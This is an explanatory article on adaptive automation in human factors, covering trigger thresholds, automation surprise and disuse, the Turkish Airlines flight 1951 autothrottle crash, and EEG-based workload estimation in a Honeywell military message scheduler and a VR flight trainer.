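# Surprise, interruption and disuse in adaptive automation

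## What adaptive automation is and how it can go wrong

Adaptive automation itself changes which tasks it does or how much help it gives during work. For example, a cockpit system might take over sorting messages when the pilot has too much to do, then return the job when the workload drops. The idea comes from human factors, the field that studies how people and machines work together, and research on it began in aviation. Adaptive automation is appealing because it can help people without being asked. But the software has to estimate from indirect evidence whether a person needs help at that moment, and its estimate is sometimes wrong or too late.

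### Fixed, adaptable and adaptive automation

A mobile phone that blocks every number on a spam list does a fixed share of the job of screening calls. A silent switch makes the automation adaptable, because the owner can hand over the whole job before a meeting and take it back afterwards. Only the owner changes the division of work. Automation is adaptive when it adjusts on its own, as some phones do by reading the owner's calendar and going silent when a meeting begins. *Toward a Characterization of Adaptive Systems* (Feigh, Dorneich and Hayes, 2012) gives the calendar phone as an example. It also counts a car's map display that zooms out as the car speeds up, though no task passes between driver and car.

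The line between fixed and adaptable automation is less clear than the phone example suggests. *Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation* (Vogl, D'Alessandro and colleagues, 2024), a review from the US Army's aeromedical laboratory, classes an ordinary autopilot as "static", or fixed. The pilot can switch it on and off, but its share of the flying stays the same while it is on.

### Where the idea came from

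In 1974, a University of Illinois project funded by the US Air Force set out to bring artificial intelligence into the cockpit. *Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003) bases its account of the project on the recollections of William Rouse, the engineer most closely associated with the idea. The team first concentrated on getting the technology to work, then found situations in which the pilot and the computer each chose a reasonable course of action but the two conflicted. They needed a way to divide the work. The standard tool was a 1951 list by the psychologist Paul Fitts of what people do better (improvising, exercising judgement) and what machines do better (repeating, responding fast). Such a list assigns each task permanently, and Rouse's team asked why it should do so when either party could do the task acceptably.

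In *Pilot Interaction with Automated Airborne Decision Making Systems*, a progress report to NASA, Rouse, Chu and colleagues (1976) modelled the cockpit mathematically as a queue. Tasks arrive at random, and two very different and imperfect servers, the pilot and the computer, handle them. The design problem was then to decide when the computer should start taking tasks and when it should stop.

The early work lacked experiments, according to *Human-Automation Interaction Research* (Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues, 2013), a history by researchers who took part. A US Navy programme on intelligent cockpits paid for some, and researchers ran a good number in the 1990s. These experiments tested adaptive automation as a remedy for two opposite problems.

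One was overload. Workload is the demand tasks place on a person's limited capacity, and in a cockpit or control room it swings from minute to minute. Researchers often measure it with NASA-TLX, a questionnaire that asks people to rate a task they have just done on mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own success.

The other problem was that people paid less attention when automation was left on all the time. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, attributes this to poor monitoring, limited feedback from the machine and lower engagement among people who have little left to do. They lose situation awareness, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and foreseeing what comes next. In a common test of situation awareness, the experimenter freezes a simulation without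 warning, hides the displays and asks the participant what was going on and what was about to happen.

An adaptive system was meant to address both problems by taking work away when workload is high and giving it back when it is low. Experiments partly support this. The National Academies cite studies in which mixing manual and automated periods lowered workload, kept operators engaged while they had control and preserved their skills. But there is less evidence from realistic systems than the volume of writing suggests. When Vogl and colleagues searched ten years of aviation research up to 2023, 133 papers passed their screening, and only 13 of those used an adaptive system. The others were reviews, design specifications and philosophical papers.

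Rouse, quoted by Inagaki, argued against leaving users to decide when the automation changes, because people need an aid most when they have the least attention to spare for it. Someone with the capacity to instruct and supervise the aid could probably do the task alone. However, a person who starts the change can anticipate it and prepare for it. Later experiments have compared changes started by the user with changes started by the system.

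### The adaptive loop

An adaptive system repeats five steps: it measures something, estimates from the measurement whether the person needs help, compares the estimate with a threshold, changes the division of work, and later gives the task back. In an example from Feigh and colleagues, a program sorts readings from bodily sensors into levels of workload. Another part of the system considers that level together with the tasks in progress. If high workload threatens the most important task, the automation takes over the less important ones and returns them when the important task is finished.

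The measurement or event that makes the system change the division of work is the trigger. Feigh and colleagues sort triggers into five classes.

| Class | What sets off the change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The user's request, or a measurement of the user's state or performance | Brain signals that indicate high workload |
| System | The machine's own condition, or its mode (a state in which it follows a particular set of rules) | A car's steering response changes with speed |
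| Environment | Conditions or events outside | An aircraft starts its defences on detecting anti-aircraft radar |
| Task or mission | The start, progress or end of a task or phase | Minor cockpit warnings stay silent during take-off and landing |
| Place and time | A location or a timer | A change ten miles before the point where descent begins |

The operator class includes both adaptable and adaptive systems. In the terms used here, a system is adaptable if it changes at the user's request and adaptive if it changes in response to a measurement of the user. Designers also combine classes, as in the workload example above.

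None of these triggers measures need directly, so the second step is always an inference. Inagaki compares their weaknesses. Events are the easiest to detect, but the same event may overload one operator and leave another with spare capacity. Bodily signals track the individual continuously, but sensors can react to brief, meaningless fluctuations. Poor performance is good evidence of trouble, but it appears only after the trouble has begun. One way to catch trouble earlier is to monitor a less important task, where performance may slip first. An experiment in 1999 used that kind of early sign with some success.

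Then comes the threshold, the value the trigger must reach before the system acts. Where to put it depends on what the two possible mistakes cost, as Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, showed for software that offers help to computer users. Let *p* be the probability, given the evidence, that the person needs help. Let *U* be the loss from helping when there is no need, and *M* the loss from not helping when there is. Acting carries an expected loss of (1 − *p*) × *U*. Holding back carries an expected loss of *p* × *M*. The two are equal at

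*p*\* = *U* / (*U* + *M*)

and the system should act whenever *p* is higher than that. Suppose a failure to help costs nine times as much as a needless intervention. The threshold is then 0.1, and the system should step in on a one-in-ten chance of need. Reverse the costs and it should wait until it is 90 per cent sure. So a designer who sets a low threshold for good reasons has also chosen to bother people fairly often.

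The formula treats *U* as a constant, but in practice it varies. An intrusion is more disruptive when the person is busy, which is also when they are most likely to need help. Horvitz therefore wanted software to take the user's attention into account and consider delaying an action until it would distract less.

In the fourth step, the task passes from the person to the machine or back. This handover is forced if the machine imposes it and voluntary if the person starts or confirms it. Either kind adds work for the person, who has to notice what has been handed over and adjust to it.

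Feigh and colleagues point out that researchers have studied when automated help should start more than how long it should last, even though unexpected autopilot disconnections have contributed to accidents. If the same threshold governs both starting and stopping, a measurement hovering near it can make control switch repeatedly between the person and the automation. Inagaki describes a 1995 experiment in which a tracking task alternated between manual and automatic control every 15, 30 or 60 seconds. Switching too fast disrupted performance.

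Queueing theory from the 1970s already had a remedy, which is to use two thresholds. Help starts when more than a certain number of tasks are waiting and stops only when the queue has fallen to some lower number. In one result that Rouse and colleagues collected, for a single server with a fixed cost for each switch, it was best either to keep the server on until the queue was empty or never to switch it off. That result includes waiting, service and switching costs, but leaves out the fact that people lose track of a task while a machine does it, which is a reason to give the task back sooner.

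### Four outcomes and two errors of timing

At any moment, the person may or may not need help, and the system may or may not give it. Horvitz worked out the threshold using a grid of these four cases, which is filled in here for the calendar phone.

| | The person needs help | The person does not need help |
|---|---|---|
| **Help starts** | Needed and given: the phone goes silent for a real meeting | Unneeded activation: the phone goes silent for a meeting that somebody cancelled, and the owner misses a call |
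| **Help does not start** | Missed activation: the phone rings in a meeting that was never in the calendar | Unneeded and withheld: the phone rings on a free afternoon, as it should |

Lowering the threshold leads to fewer missed activations but more unneeded ones, and raising it does the opposite. To reduce both at once, the designer needs better evidence.

The grid leaves out timing, and a system can be right about the need but act at the wrong time. A trigger that waits for performance to drop is likely to bring help late. By the time the automation takes the task, the person may have found a way to cope, and the help is then an unneeded activation. Hancock and colleagues warn that aid at the wrong time can interfere with operators and add to the demands on them. Automation can also hand a task back late, as when a phone stays silent for an hour after a meeting ends. In a cockpit, a late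 return means that the pilot spends longer away from the task and has more to catch up on. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, include a late or "bumpy" transfer of control among the circumstances that can turn a minor problem in flight into a serious one.

### How errors lead to surprise, distrust and disuse

An automation surprise occurs when automation does something its user did not expect or cannot explain, or fails to do what the user expected. From studies of airline crews, Woods and Sarter concluded that the danger is greatest when three conditions coincide: the automation acts without having just been told to, the user does not fully understand it, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next. Adaptive automation meets the first condition by definition, so whether it surprises people depends heavily on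 the other two.

A complicated trigger makes the automation's actions hard to understand. Inagaki imagines two conditions that differ only slightly. The operator believes that the first holds, but the software has detected the second and the system responds correctly by its own rules, so the response makes no sense to the operator. Any of the errors above can cause the same confusion, and so can appropriate help. Displays do not reliably clear up the confusion. The crews that Woods and Sarter studied mostly discovered a misunderstanding from the aircraft's behaviour, for instance when it flew through the altitude at which they expected it to level off. Finding out this way can leave little time to recover.

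Automated help can also interrupt people without surprising them. Feigh and colleagues summarise research from several fields that links badly handled interruptions to more errors, more frustration and stress, and worse decisions. Woods and Sarter heard complaints about cockpit automation such as "Stop interrupting me while I am busy". They explain that when problems build up, a person has more to monitor, decide and communicate, and any extra work the automation creates adds to this load. An unneeded activation is a nuisance in a quiet period, but a system triggered by high workload is designed to act in busy periods, so its mistakes will tend to happen when they do the most harm.

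Repeated errors reduce trust. Inagaki adopts an account in which trust in a machine depends partly on consistent performance and partly on understanding how it works. Unneeded and missed activations make the system seem inconsistent, and surprises make users doubt that they understand it. A user who finds the system both inconsistent and hard to understand has little reason to leave it on.

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley named two ways reliance on automation can go wrong. Misuse is relying on automation too much, so that people stop checking it or let it bias their decisions. Disuse is switching off, ignoring or rejecting automation that would have helped. They found that false alarms are a common cause of disuse, often because designers balance false alarms against omissions without considering how rarely the condition being detected occurs. When automation is rarely needed, even a good detector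 can produce mostly unneeded activations.

Missed activations do the most harm when combined with misuse. Someone who has stopped watching a task because help has always come before may not notice the one time it fails to start. Disuse does similar harm, because a system that is off can't help when it is needed later. But if a system interrupts more than it helps, turning it off is a sound decision rather than disuse. Counting the people who turned a system off therefore can't show how many of them made a sound decision without evidence of what the system would have done for them.

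## An automatic mode change that surprised a crew: Turkish Airlines flight 1951

On 25 February 2009, Turkish Airlines flight 1951 from Istanbul crashed in a field about 1.5 kilometres short of its runway at Amsterdam Schiphol Airport. Nine of the 135 people on the Boeing 737-800 died, including all three pilots, and another 120 were injured. According to the Dutch Safety Board's final report, *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol Airport, 25 February 2009* (2010), the automation that controls engine thrust cut the engines to idle at 2,000 feet, as if the aircraft were about to touch down, because a sensor gave a false height. The pilots did not react to the loss of speed until a stall warning went off at 460 feet.

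This automation, which pilots call the autothrottle, responded to altitude, not to the pilots' state. It had no measure of their workload and no rule for helping them, so it was not adaptive automation in the strict sense. But it did change its own task during the flight when it stopped holding the speed the crew had selected. This was in effect a forced handover of speed control to the pilots, who did not know they had received it.

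### A false height and a mode meant for landing

A 737-800 has two radio altimeters, which measure height above the ground by timing the echo of a radio signal. The right one supplies the first officer's display and the right autopilot. The left one supplies the captain's display, the left autopilot and, normally, the autothrottle. The autothrottle changes to the right altimeter only if the left altimeter's computer marks its reading as unusable. On flight 1951 the left altimeter repeatedly gave a height of −8 feet, but its computer labelled the value as normal and no failure warning appeared. The Board never established through its tests why the reading was wrong.

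Just before the wheels touch the runway, the autothrottle enters a mode called "retard flare" and pulls the thrust levers back to idle. It does this when four conditions are met: the measured height is below 27 feet, the flaps are out by more than 12.5 degrees, the autothrottle is controlling speed, and the aircraft is not holding a selected altitude or moving to one. As flight 1951 flew level at 2,000 feet with its flaps out, the false height reading satisfied the first condition, and only the last was unmet. Then the crew selected a descent, which ended the altitude hold, and about two seconds later the autothrottle was in retard flare mode.

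They needed that descent because air traffic control had lined them up above the glide path, a radio beam that slopes down to the runway. Aircraft normally meet the beam from below, but flight 1951 reached the line of the runway only 5.5 nautical miles out, about 170 feet above the beam. The crew now had to lose height and speed together, so they would expect the engines to go to idle. The autothrottle did idle the engines, but for a different reason, which the crew did not know about.

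Meanwhile, the right autopilot, which was receiving the correct height from its own altimeter, kept the aircraft on the glide path. Without thrust, it could do this only by raising the nose further as the speed fell.

### What the displays showed and what the crew believed

The only direct sign of the change was the word RETARD in the row of labels at the top of each pilot's main display, which shows the current modes. The autothrottle's label should have been MCP SPD, meaning that it was holding the speed set on the control panel. The Board commissioned a separate study of the crew's actions from Sidney Dekker, a human factors researcher. His *Report of the Flight Crew Human Factors Investigation* (Dekker, 2009) pointed out that RETARD also labels an ordinary descent mode, in which the engines idle for a while but the autothrottle continues to protect the speed. The display did not distinguish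 between the two modes, and the crew had used the ordinary one about five minutes earlier.

The crew had other signs that the altimeter had failed. The captain's display showed a height of −8 feet. A horn that warns of landing with the wheels up had sounded several times, first at more than 8,000 feet, and the captain had remarked "radio altimeter". The crew also tried and failed to engage the left autopilot in addition to the right. Shortly after the autothrottle changed mode, the safety pilot, a third pilot on board because the first officer was still in training, said that they had a radio altimeter failure, and the captain acknowledged it.

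The crew knew about the bad sensor but not that the autothrottle relied on it. The first officer was flying with the right autopilot engaged, and the documentation for 737 pilots implied that the automation would therefore use the right altimeter. The Dutch Safety Board found no pilot manual or course that explained that the autothrottle used the left one. A Boeing guide forbade using the autothrottle for landing with a failed altimeter, but it covered faults that crews found before departure, so this crew had no reason to consult it.

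### The last 100 seconds

The Board reconstructed the approach from the flight recorders.

| Time | Height (feet) | Speed (knots) | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:24:09 | 2,000 | 175 | The aircraft lines up with the runway, above the glide path |
| Seconds later | 2,000 | 168 | The crew select a descent; the autothrottle enters its landing mode |
| 10:24:46 | 1,300 | 169 | The aircraft reaches the glide path |
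| 10:25:10 | 900 | 158 | The crew select the final flap setting, and then a speed of 144 knots |
| 10:25:23 | 750 | 144 | The speed drops below the selected value |
| 10:25:47 | 460 | 107 | The stall warning starts |
| 10:25:56 | About 350 | | The thrust levers reach full power |
| 10:26:02 | 0 | | The recording ends as the aircraft hits the ground |

For about the first 75 of these 100 seconds, the aircraft did what the crew wanted. The speed should then have settled at 144 knots and the thrust should have risen to hold it there, but neither happened. For the next 24 seconds the pilots were busy with the landing checklist, which the steep descent had delayed. They spent nine seconds trying to set the speed brakes, whose warning light had come on because the two altimeters disagreed. The captain called out "500 feet", which he could have read on the right of his display. The left side, at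 the same eye level, showed a speed of about 125 knots, 19 below the selected value. At about that time the box around the speed turned amber and began to flash. The safety pilot, who was there to catch what the other pilots missed, was passing a message to the cabin crew.

The stall warning shakes the control columns violently shortly before the wings lose their lift, when a crew can still recover. Within a second of the warning, somebody, probably the first officer, pushed the thrust levers forward. The captain then took control, and the first officer probably let go. The autothrottle pulled the levers back, as it does in its landing mode as soon as nobody is pushing them. The pilots switched it off, but the levers stayed at idle for another seven seconds. By the time they reached full power, the aircraft had stalled and needed 500 to 800 feet of height to recover. Simulator tests showed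 that immediate full thrust would have saved the flight.

The first push on the levers would have worked in the mode the autothrottle is normally in at that stage of flight. Human factors researchers call this a mode error, meaning an action that suits one mode but is taken while the system is in another. Mode confusion is the state of mind behind it, in which users have lost track of the mode or don't know what it implies.

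### Why crews miss mode changes

*Automation surprises* (Sarter, Woods and Billings, 1997) traced such events to a difference between what the crew think the automation is doing and what it is doing. Flight 1951 met all three of Woods and Sarter's conditions for a dangerous surprise: a change that nobody had commanded, weak feedback, and a gap in the crew's mental model (their working idea of how the system behaves). Weak feedback and a faulty model make each other worse. Pilots look at a mode label when their model leads them to expect a change, so a pilot whose model has a gap has no reason to look at the label that could correct it.

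Aircraft behaviour alerted most of the crews that Woods and Sarter studied, but it was little help here. It matched the crew's expectations for over a minute, and after that the clue was that something had not changed. Dekker cites research in which people monitoring changing processes had great difficulty noticing such non-events. He also criticises the label RETARD, because reading and interpreting a word takes attention, and because this word describes the autothrottle's state without indicating what the autothrottle will do next.

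Eye-tracking studies suggest that this crew's neglect of the label was ordinary. In one that Dekker reports (Mumaw, Sarter and Wickens, 2001), pilots did not look at the label during 53 per cent of the mode changes they had made themselves, 45 per cent of the automatic changes they expected and 62 per cent of the automatic changes they did not expect, which were the ones they most needed to see. Twenty seconds after an unexpected change, they still had not looked in 40 per cent of cases.

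Björklund, Alfredsson and Dekker (2006) tracked the eyes of both pilots on 12 flights with 512 mode changes. The airline's procedure was to check the mode label and then call the change out, and crews did both in that order for 29 of the changes. For about 40 per cent of the changes, they never looked at the label. These figures imply that missing a mode change is usually harmless, because accidents would otherwise be far more common.

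In *Automation surprise*, De Boer and Hurts (2017) surveyed a representative sample of 200 Dutch airline pilots, who reported about three automation surprises each per year of routine flying. Fewer than one in ten led to an undesired state of the aircraft, such as a wrong speed or height. If those cases were typical, the average pilot has a surprise that leads to such a state less than once every three years. But pilots can report only the surprises they noticed and remember. A wrong mode that corrected itself before anyone looked would not be in the data, so three a year is better read as the number of mismatches pilots noticed, not the total.

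### Design failure or monitoring failure

Commentators have disagreed about how much the crew was to blame for the accident. Dekker held that the design and the training had created a trap that an experienced crew could not have seen. The captain had almost 11,000 hours on the 737, and Dekker concluded that if this was not enough protection, few airlines could feel safe. In *Case Study Turkish Airlines 1951* (2016), the pilot and writer James Albright complained that the investigators blamed Boeing and mentioned the crew "as if they were bystanders to the crash". According to NL Times' *U.S. pressured Dutch Safety Board to downplay tech faults* (2020), the Board's report included American comments that it had not properly emphasised some of the pilots' errors.

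The Dutch Safety Board found fault with both. It called the autothrottle's design unsafe and argued that Boeing should have recognised a safety problem in 2004, when a Boeing review considered two flights on which the landing mode had started at 2,100 and 1,200 feet. Boeing ran statistical analyses and simulator tests and decided that pilots had enough warnings to step in, which made their monitoring the main defence against a known fault.

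Boeing also lacked an accurate count of how often the defence was needed. The accident aircraft had produced 148 false height readings on 1,143 flights in ten months, and pilots had reported only a few. On two recent flights the landing mode had started too early, as it did on flight 1951. Neither crew filed a report, because the fault did not recur, so Boeing had no record of these recoveries. Boeing calculated its low failure rate over all flying hours, although this fault could cut the thrust only during the approach. The Board suggested that dividing by approach time might give a more accurate figure.

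The Board found that the crew failed to monitor speed and nose angle and carried out the stall recovery incorrectly. It also found that they should have abandoned the landing. In poor visibility, Turkish Airlines required pilots to abandon an approach if the aircraft was not fully set up by 1,000 feet. At that height flight 1951 was too fast, its engines were at idle, its flaps were not in their final position and the checklist was unfinished. Nobody on board understood the fault, but the crew could have followed the rule without diagnosing it, and pressing the go-around button would have kept the aircraft safe. Yet the Board cited research by the Flight Safety Foundation, an international safety body, in which many crews landed from approaches that broke such rules, especially those on thrust and checklists.

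A *New York Times* investigation revived the dispute in January 2020 and prompted the Board to publish Dekker's study. The newspaper's *A Decade Later, Dutch Officials Publish a Study Critical of Boeing* reported that the Board had left out or played down the study's key findings. The Board's report does contain Dekker's explanation of the gap in the manuals and his point about how hard it is to notice that something is missing. NL Times therefore understated the overlap when it reported that about one page of the study reached the final report. Dekker was harder on Boeing's response to the accident, which was to tell crews to monitor their instruments carefully. He thought this ignored decades of evidence that people are poor monitors of reliable machines and left the aircraft vulnerable to a single faulty sensor.

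The design explains the first 75 seconds well, because the crew could not reasonably have learned from monitoring what RETARD meant, and the aircraft was behaving as they wished. It explains the last 24 seconds less well, because a pilot can see that the speed is too low without understanding the autothrottle, and three pilots missed it. The Board cited distractions and evidence that speed is harder to read at a glance on a modern strip display than on the old round dial, but it acknowledged that the reason was unclear. Other crews had caught the same fault, so the crash was not inevitable, but the false readings were too frequent to rely safely on every crew catching it.

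A later survey of airline pilots tends to support Dekker's view, though he co-wrote it. In *Models of Automation Surprise* (2017), De Boer and Dekker compared two explanations of surprise. One places it in the individual pilot's thinking, and the other in how people and equipment together make sense of a situation. The survey data fitted the second well. That helps explain everyday surprises, but it cannot settle how much the three pilots of flight 1951 should have noticed.

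### Comparing sensors, training crews and changing the warnings

The most direct remedy is to make the landing mode depend on more than one sensor. Boeing already had software that allowed the mode only if the two altimeters agreed to within 20 feet. On flight 1951 they differed by about 2,000 feet. Comparing two altimeters does not show which one is wrong, but the software can block the mode whenever they disagree. The pilots may then have to close the thrust levers themselves at touchdown, which is far less dangerous than losing thrust in the air.

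New aircraft had this software from 2006, but it did not work with the make of autothrottle in about 1,200 older aircraft, including the one that crashed. No aviation authority had required the software. The Board's tests showed that the landing mode could still start wrongly in some circumstances even with the software installed. After the accident, Boeing began looking into a version for the older autothrottles. Claims Journal's *Turkish Airlines crash News* credits the accident with a life-saving fix across thousands of 737 cockpits, but gives no figure for how many failures the fix has prevented.

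Training can teach pilots to detect a fault or to recover from its effects. Dekker quotes *Flight Crew Reliance on Automation* (2004), a paper from the CAA, the British aviation regulator, which reported that people were poor at detecting failures in consistently reliable automation and that training did not significantly change this. Recovery training has a clearer purpose, because the captain had qualified on the 737 about 13 years earlier and the rules had not required him to practise recovering from a stall warning since then. In July 2009 Turkish Airlines added stall recovery to its regular simulator sessions and introduced separate sessions on stalls at low height. The Board recommended that regulators require such practice everywhere. Its report came out ten months after the airline's change, too soon to measure the effect.

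Calling out each mode change is a simpler remedy, and the Board considered it proven to raise awareness, but crews stop doing it when they are busy. Dekker describes a study of 19 flights in which he and Goteman found that pilots in high-workload periods left out 21 of 40 mode callouts. A clearer label would help only a pilot who looked at it. Also showing the system's reasons, which researchers later tested with Army pilots, could fill some gaps in the user's understanding of the system but would still compete for the same attention.

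The Board recommended that Boeing and the American and European regulators assess an audible low-speed warning and make it compulsory if it proved effective. A sound could reach pilots who were looking at a checklist, and it would give them something to notice when an expected change did not happen. To be useful, it would have to come well before the stall warning, which left the crew of flight 1951 enough time to recover only if they did everything right.

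## Reading workload from brain and heart signals: a message system for soldiers

The autothrottle on flight 1951 had no information about how busy the pilots were. In the mid-2000s, a team at Honeywell Laboratories in Minneapolis built the Communications Scheduler, which estimated a soldier's workload from brain and heart signals and held back less urgent radio messages when the estimate was high. *Considering Etiquette in the Design of an Adaptive System* (Dorneich, Ververs and colleagues, 2012) reports a field experiment in which people did their main tasks much better with the scheduler but could not answer any questions about the messages it had held back.

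The US Army and the military research agency DARPA paid for the work. The Army was planning to give small units far more networked information, which could overload their leaders. A platoon leader commands roughly 16 to 44 soldiers and has to follow the radio while moving, planning and watching for the enemy. An interruption at the wrong moment can make the leader forget a count or an order. But a message about another unit may stop the platoon from firing on friendly troops, so withholding messages is also risky.

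### How the scheduler estimated workload and sorted messages

The soldier wore a cap of electrodes for electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity at the scalp, and a patch for electrocardiography (ECG), which records the heart's. A laptop in a backpack filtered out eye blinks and muscle activity, then measured the strength of the EEG signal in five frequency bands: theta (4–8 cycles per second), alpha (8–12), low beta (12–16), high beta (16–30) and gamma (30–44). The balance between bands shifts with mental effort. In a later Honeywell test, gamma activity rose with workload at every electrode site, and alpha activity fell at several.

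These patterns differ from person to person and drift over time, so the team retrained the software for each participant before each day's trials. They recorded the person's signals for five to ten minutes under light and heavy task loads, and the software learned to tell the two apart. The software was a classifier, a program that sorts measurements into categories. It combined three statistical methods, which *Supporting Real-time Cognitive State Classification on a Mobile Individual* (Dorneich, Whitlow and colleagues, 2007) describes in detail. Each method labelled the workload low or high ten times a second, and the classifier took the majority label. The system then used the most common label over two seconds, so that a brief change in the signal would not trigger it.

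What happened to a message depended on this label and on the message's priority.

| | Workload rated low | Workload rated high |
|---|---|---|
| **High-priority message** | A tone, then the spoken message | A louder, more noticeable tone, then the spoken message |
| **Low-priority message** | The spoken message | Text on a handheld computer, to read later |

The experimenters had assigned the priorities in advance, so the scheduler never had to judge how important a message was. In real operations, a person or a system would have to make that judgment and would sometimes get it wrong.

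A high workload reading was enough for the scheduler to start diverting messages, but it stopped only when the reading was low and the soldier had read the waiting texts and pressed a button marked "Messages Read". *Neuro-Physiologically-Driven Adaptive Automation to Improve Decision Making Under Stress* (Dorneich, Ververs and colleagues, 2006) explains that a spoken message could be misleading if the soldier had not yet read the earlier ones. And if an expected message did not arrive, the soldier might not know whether the scheduler had diverted it or something had gone wrong in the mission.

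There was another reason not to rely on the sensors to decide when to stop helping. If the help works, the user's workload falls, and the sensors register a calm person even though the situation is as demanding as before. A system that stopped at that point would return the full workload to the user in the middle of the crisis. Mathan, Dorneich and Whitlow (2005), in *Automation Etiquette in the Augmented Cognition Context*, identified this as a source of automation surprise and proposed using evidence from the task to decide when to end each kind of help. In their virtual-reality version of the system, for example, navigation cues stopped only when the user reached the destination. That version also showed an icon whenever it was deferring messages, so that users would not assume that no messages were arriving.

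### What people gained and lost in the field

Eight men aged 21 to 42, none with military experience, tested the scheduler while walking a familiar route in a field behind the Honeywell building. Each played a platoon leader, and recorded voices on the radio played the company commander and three squads. The participants had to maintain running counts of the civilians, enemies and friendly soldiers reported to them, while ignoring counts meant for two other leaders. They also had to keep track of their squads and order the right one forward. Twice a minute, a handheld computer interrupted them with an arithmetic problem.

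Each man worked under low and high load, both with and without the scheduler. He received an average of 3.8 messages a minute under low load and 8.7 under high load. The high-load messages included low-priority ones about the wider mission, and he answered three questions about these at the end of the period. The 2006 report gives percentages for the first two tasks, and the 2012 article gives the other figures.

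| Under high load | Without the scheduler | With the scheduler |
|---|---|---|
| Counts reported correctly | 67.4% | 95.7% |
| Correct squad sent forward | 68.2% | 95.8% |
| Time to respond to an arithmetic alert | 8.6 seconds | 3.8 seconds |
| Questions about mission messages answered correctly | 30% | 0% |

All these differences except the one in response time were statistically significant. The men also rated the high-load periods as less demanding and less frustrating with the scheduler. Under low load, the scheduler made no significant difference to either of the first two tasks, but the men were still more confident that they were performing well when they had it.

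The improvements are large for such a small group, and they make sense because counting, tracking squads and doing arithmetic all draw on working memory. One participant said that the arithmetic was "very effective at wiping out count memory". With fewer voices on the radio, he had less to remember at once.

The score of zero was almost inevitable, because the questions covered only messages that the scheduler had diverted, and the participants answered them before reading those messages. The result therefore measures a delay in learning about the mission, and the experiment did not test whether the men caught up afterwards. Even without the scheduler, they had missed most of this information because they were already ignoring the less important messages. The score also rests on only five people, since a recording fault lost the data for the other three. The delay can still matter, for example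 if a leader needs to know a friendly unit's position but won't read the message about it for another ten minutes.

In an earlier test of the virtual-reality version with thirteen experienced video-game players, the scheduler improved awareness rather than reducing it. Mathan and colleagues reported that players using the scheduler responded to twice as many messages and did almost twice as well on tests of situation awareness. The test questions were about the state of the mission, which players could follow better if they heard the important messages properly. Whether holding messages back helps or harms awareness therefore depends partly on what a person needs to be aware of. Other adaptive systems have shown the same trade-off as the field experiment. *Cognitive effects of prolonged continuous human-machine interaction* (Hinss, Brock and Roy, 2022), a review of systems that respond to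 a user's mental state, cites one in which performance rose while situation awareness fell.

The experiment did not isolate the brain sensors' contribution to the improvement. It compared conditions with and without the scheduler, but did not compare the EEG trigger with a simpler one. A simpler trigger might have done as well, because messages were designed to arrive more than twice as fast during high load, and a program could have detected that by counting them. A different experiment, with a different task, compared an EEG trigger with a button.

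### How accurate the workload estimate was

According to the 2012 article, the classifier was right 70 to 95% of the time for people who were moving. The figure comes from the same field trials, and the equipment and methods are now about twenty years old, so it doesn't show how well a present-day classifier would do. It is still worth examining because accuracy is reported in much the same way for later systems.

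Dorneich and colleagues had usable data from seven participants, with a mean of 74.4%. The best result was 95%, so the other six must have averaged about 71%, near the bottom of the 70 to 95% range. Guessing would have scored 50%, because the measure averages two rates: the share of high-load moments that the classifier labelled high and the share of low-load moments that it labelled low. These results came from EEG alone, without the heart signal.

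The test was stricter than many at the time. It scored the classifier every two seconds rather than over a whole period, and it used data recorded later than the training data. Tests that take training and test data from the same stretch of recording tend to overstate a classifier's accuracy, because the signal has had no time to drift.

The team then took a version of the system to a 12-day exercise with a National Guard platoon, which ended in a 24-hour mission with ambushes, a village search and soap bullets that stung. Nobody could script the workload there, so Dorneich, Mathan and colleagues (2007), in *An Evaluation of Real-time Cognitive State Classification in a Harsh Operational Environment*, had two experts watch video of the leaders and rate their workload from moment to moment. The experts agreed 83.6% of the time. They settled the rest by discussion, and the team tested the classifier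 against the resulting ratings.

This study also reported "95% accuracy", but here the figure is the chance that the classifier scores a randomly chosen high-workload moment above a randomly chosen low-workload one. It is for the platoon leader alone, after the team had added heart data and trained the classifier on nine tenths of the recordings. When they trained it on half the recordings and tested it on the other half, his figure was 87%. The heart data helped the platoon sergeant most, raising his result in the same half-split test from 66% to 83%.

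Mathan, Whitlow and colleagues (2007), in *Neurophysiological Estimation of Interruptibility*, found that accuracy also depends on how long the system waits before responding. An EEG classifier scored 0.72 on the same kind of score for three leaders in an hour-long mission, and smoothing its output over ten seconds raised this to 0.86. But smoothing delays the system's response, and in the scheduler's high-load condition a new message arrived about every seven seconds, so a message or two could get through before the help began.

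In the same mission, the software had to discard an average of 26% of the samples because movement or electrical noise had spoiled them. During those gaps, a system in use could carry on as before and risk acting on old information, or do nothing and miss an activation whenever a gap fell in a busy period.

### A flight trainer that gave some pilots the same rating throughout

A more recent project tried to avoid retraining a classifier for every person every day. *Prototyping and Evaluating a Real-time Neuro-Adaptive Virtual Reality Flight Training System* (van Weelden, Prinsen and colleagues, December 2025) describes a simulator that adjusts the difficulty of a flying lesson to the trainee's EEG. The team trained the classifier on six other novice pilots, in whom it reached 78% accuracy, and then used it unchanged on 15 pilots of the Royal Netherlands Air Force.

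Each pilot flew two sessions of five two-minute trials. In one session, the difficulty rose step by step from level 1 to level 5 regardless of the classifier's output. In the other, the pilot began at level 3, and the simulator raised the difficulty one level after a trial that the classifier labelled "low" workload and lowered it one level after a trial labelled "high".

Everybody flew the same five levels in the fixed session, so it works as a check on the classifier. The team published every label, and counting them gives this result.

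| Level | Conditions | Pilots rated "high", out of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clear weather | 7 |
| 2 | Mist | 4 |
| 3 | Heavy fog, with nothing visible outside | 6 |
| 4 | Mist, and the instrument showing the horizon has failed | 7 |
| 5 | Heavy fog, with sloping cloud that looks like the horizon | 5 |

The classifier rated more pilots "high" in clear weather than in the hardest condition. It rated six pilots "low" at all five levels and two pilots "high" at all five.

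This gives reason to doubt the labels but does not prove them wrong, because five identical labels might be correct for any one pilot. The designers set the difficulty of each level, but the workload it causes depends on the pilot. These pilots had between 0 and 380 hours of flying experience, so one may have found all five levels easy and another may have struggled from the start. Because the only categories were "low" and "high", a pilot's workload could also have risen at each level without changing the label.

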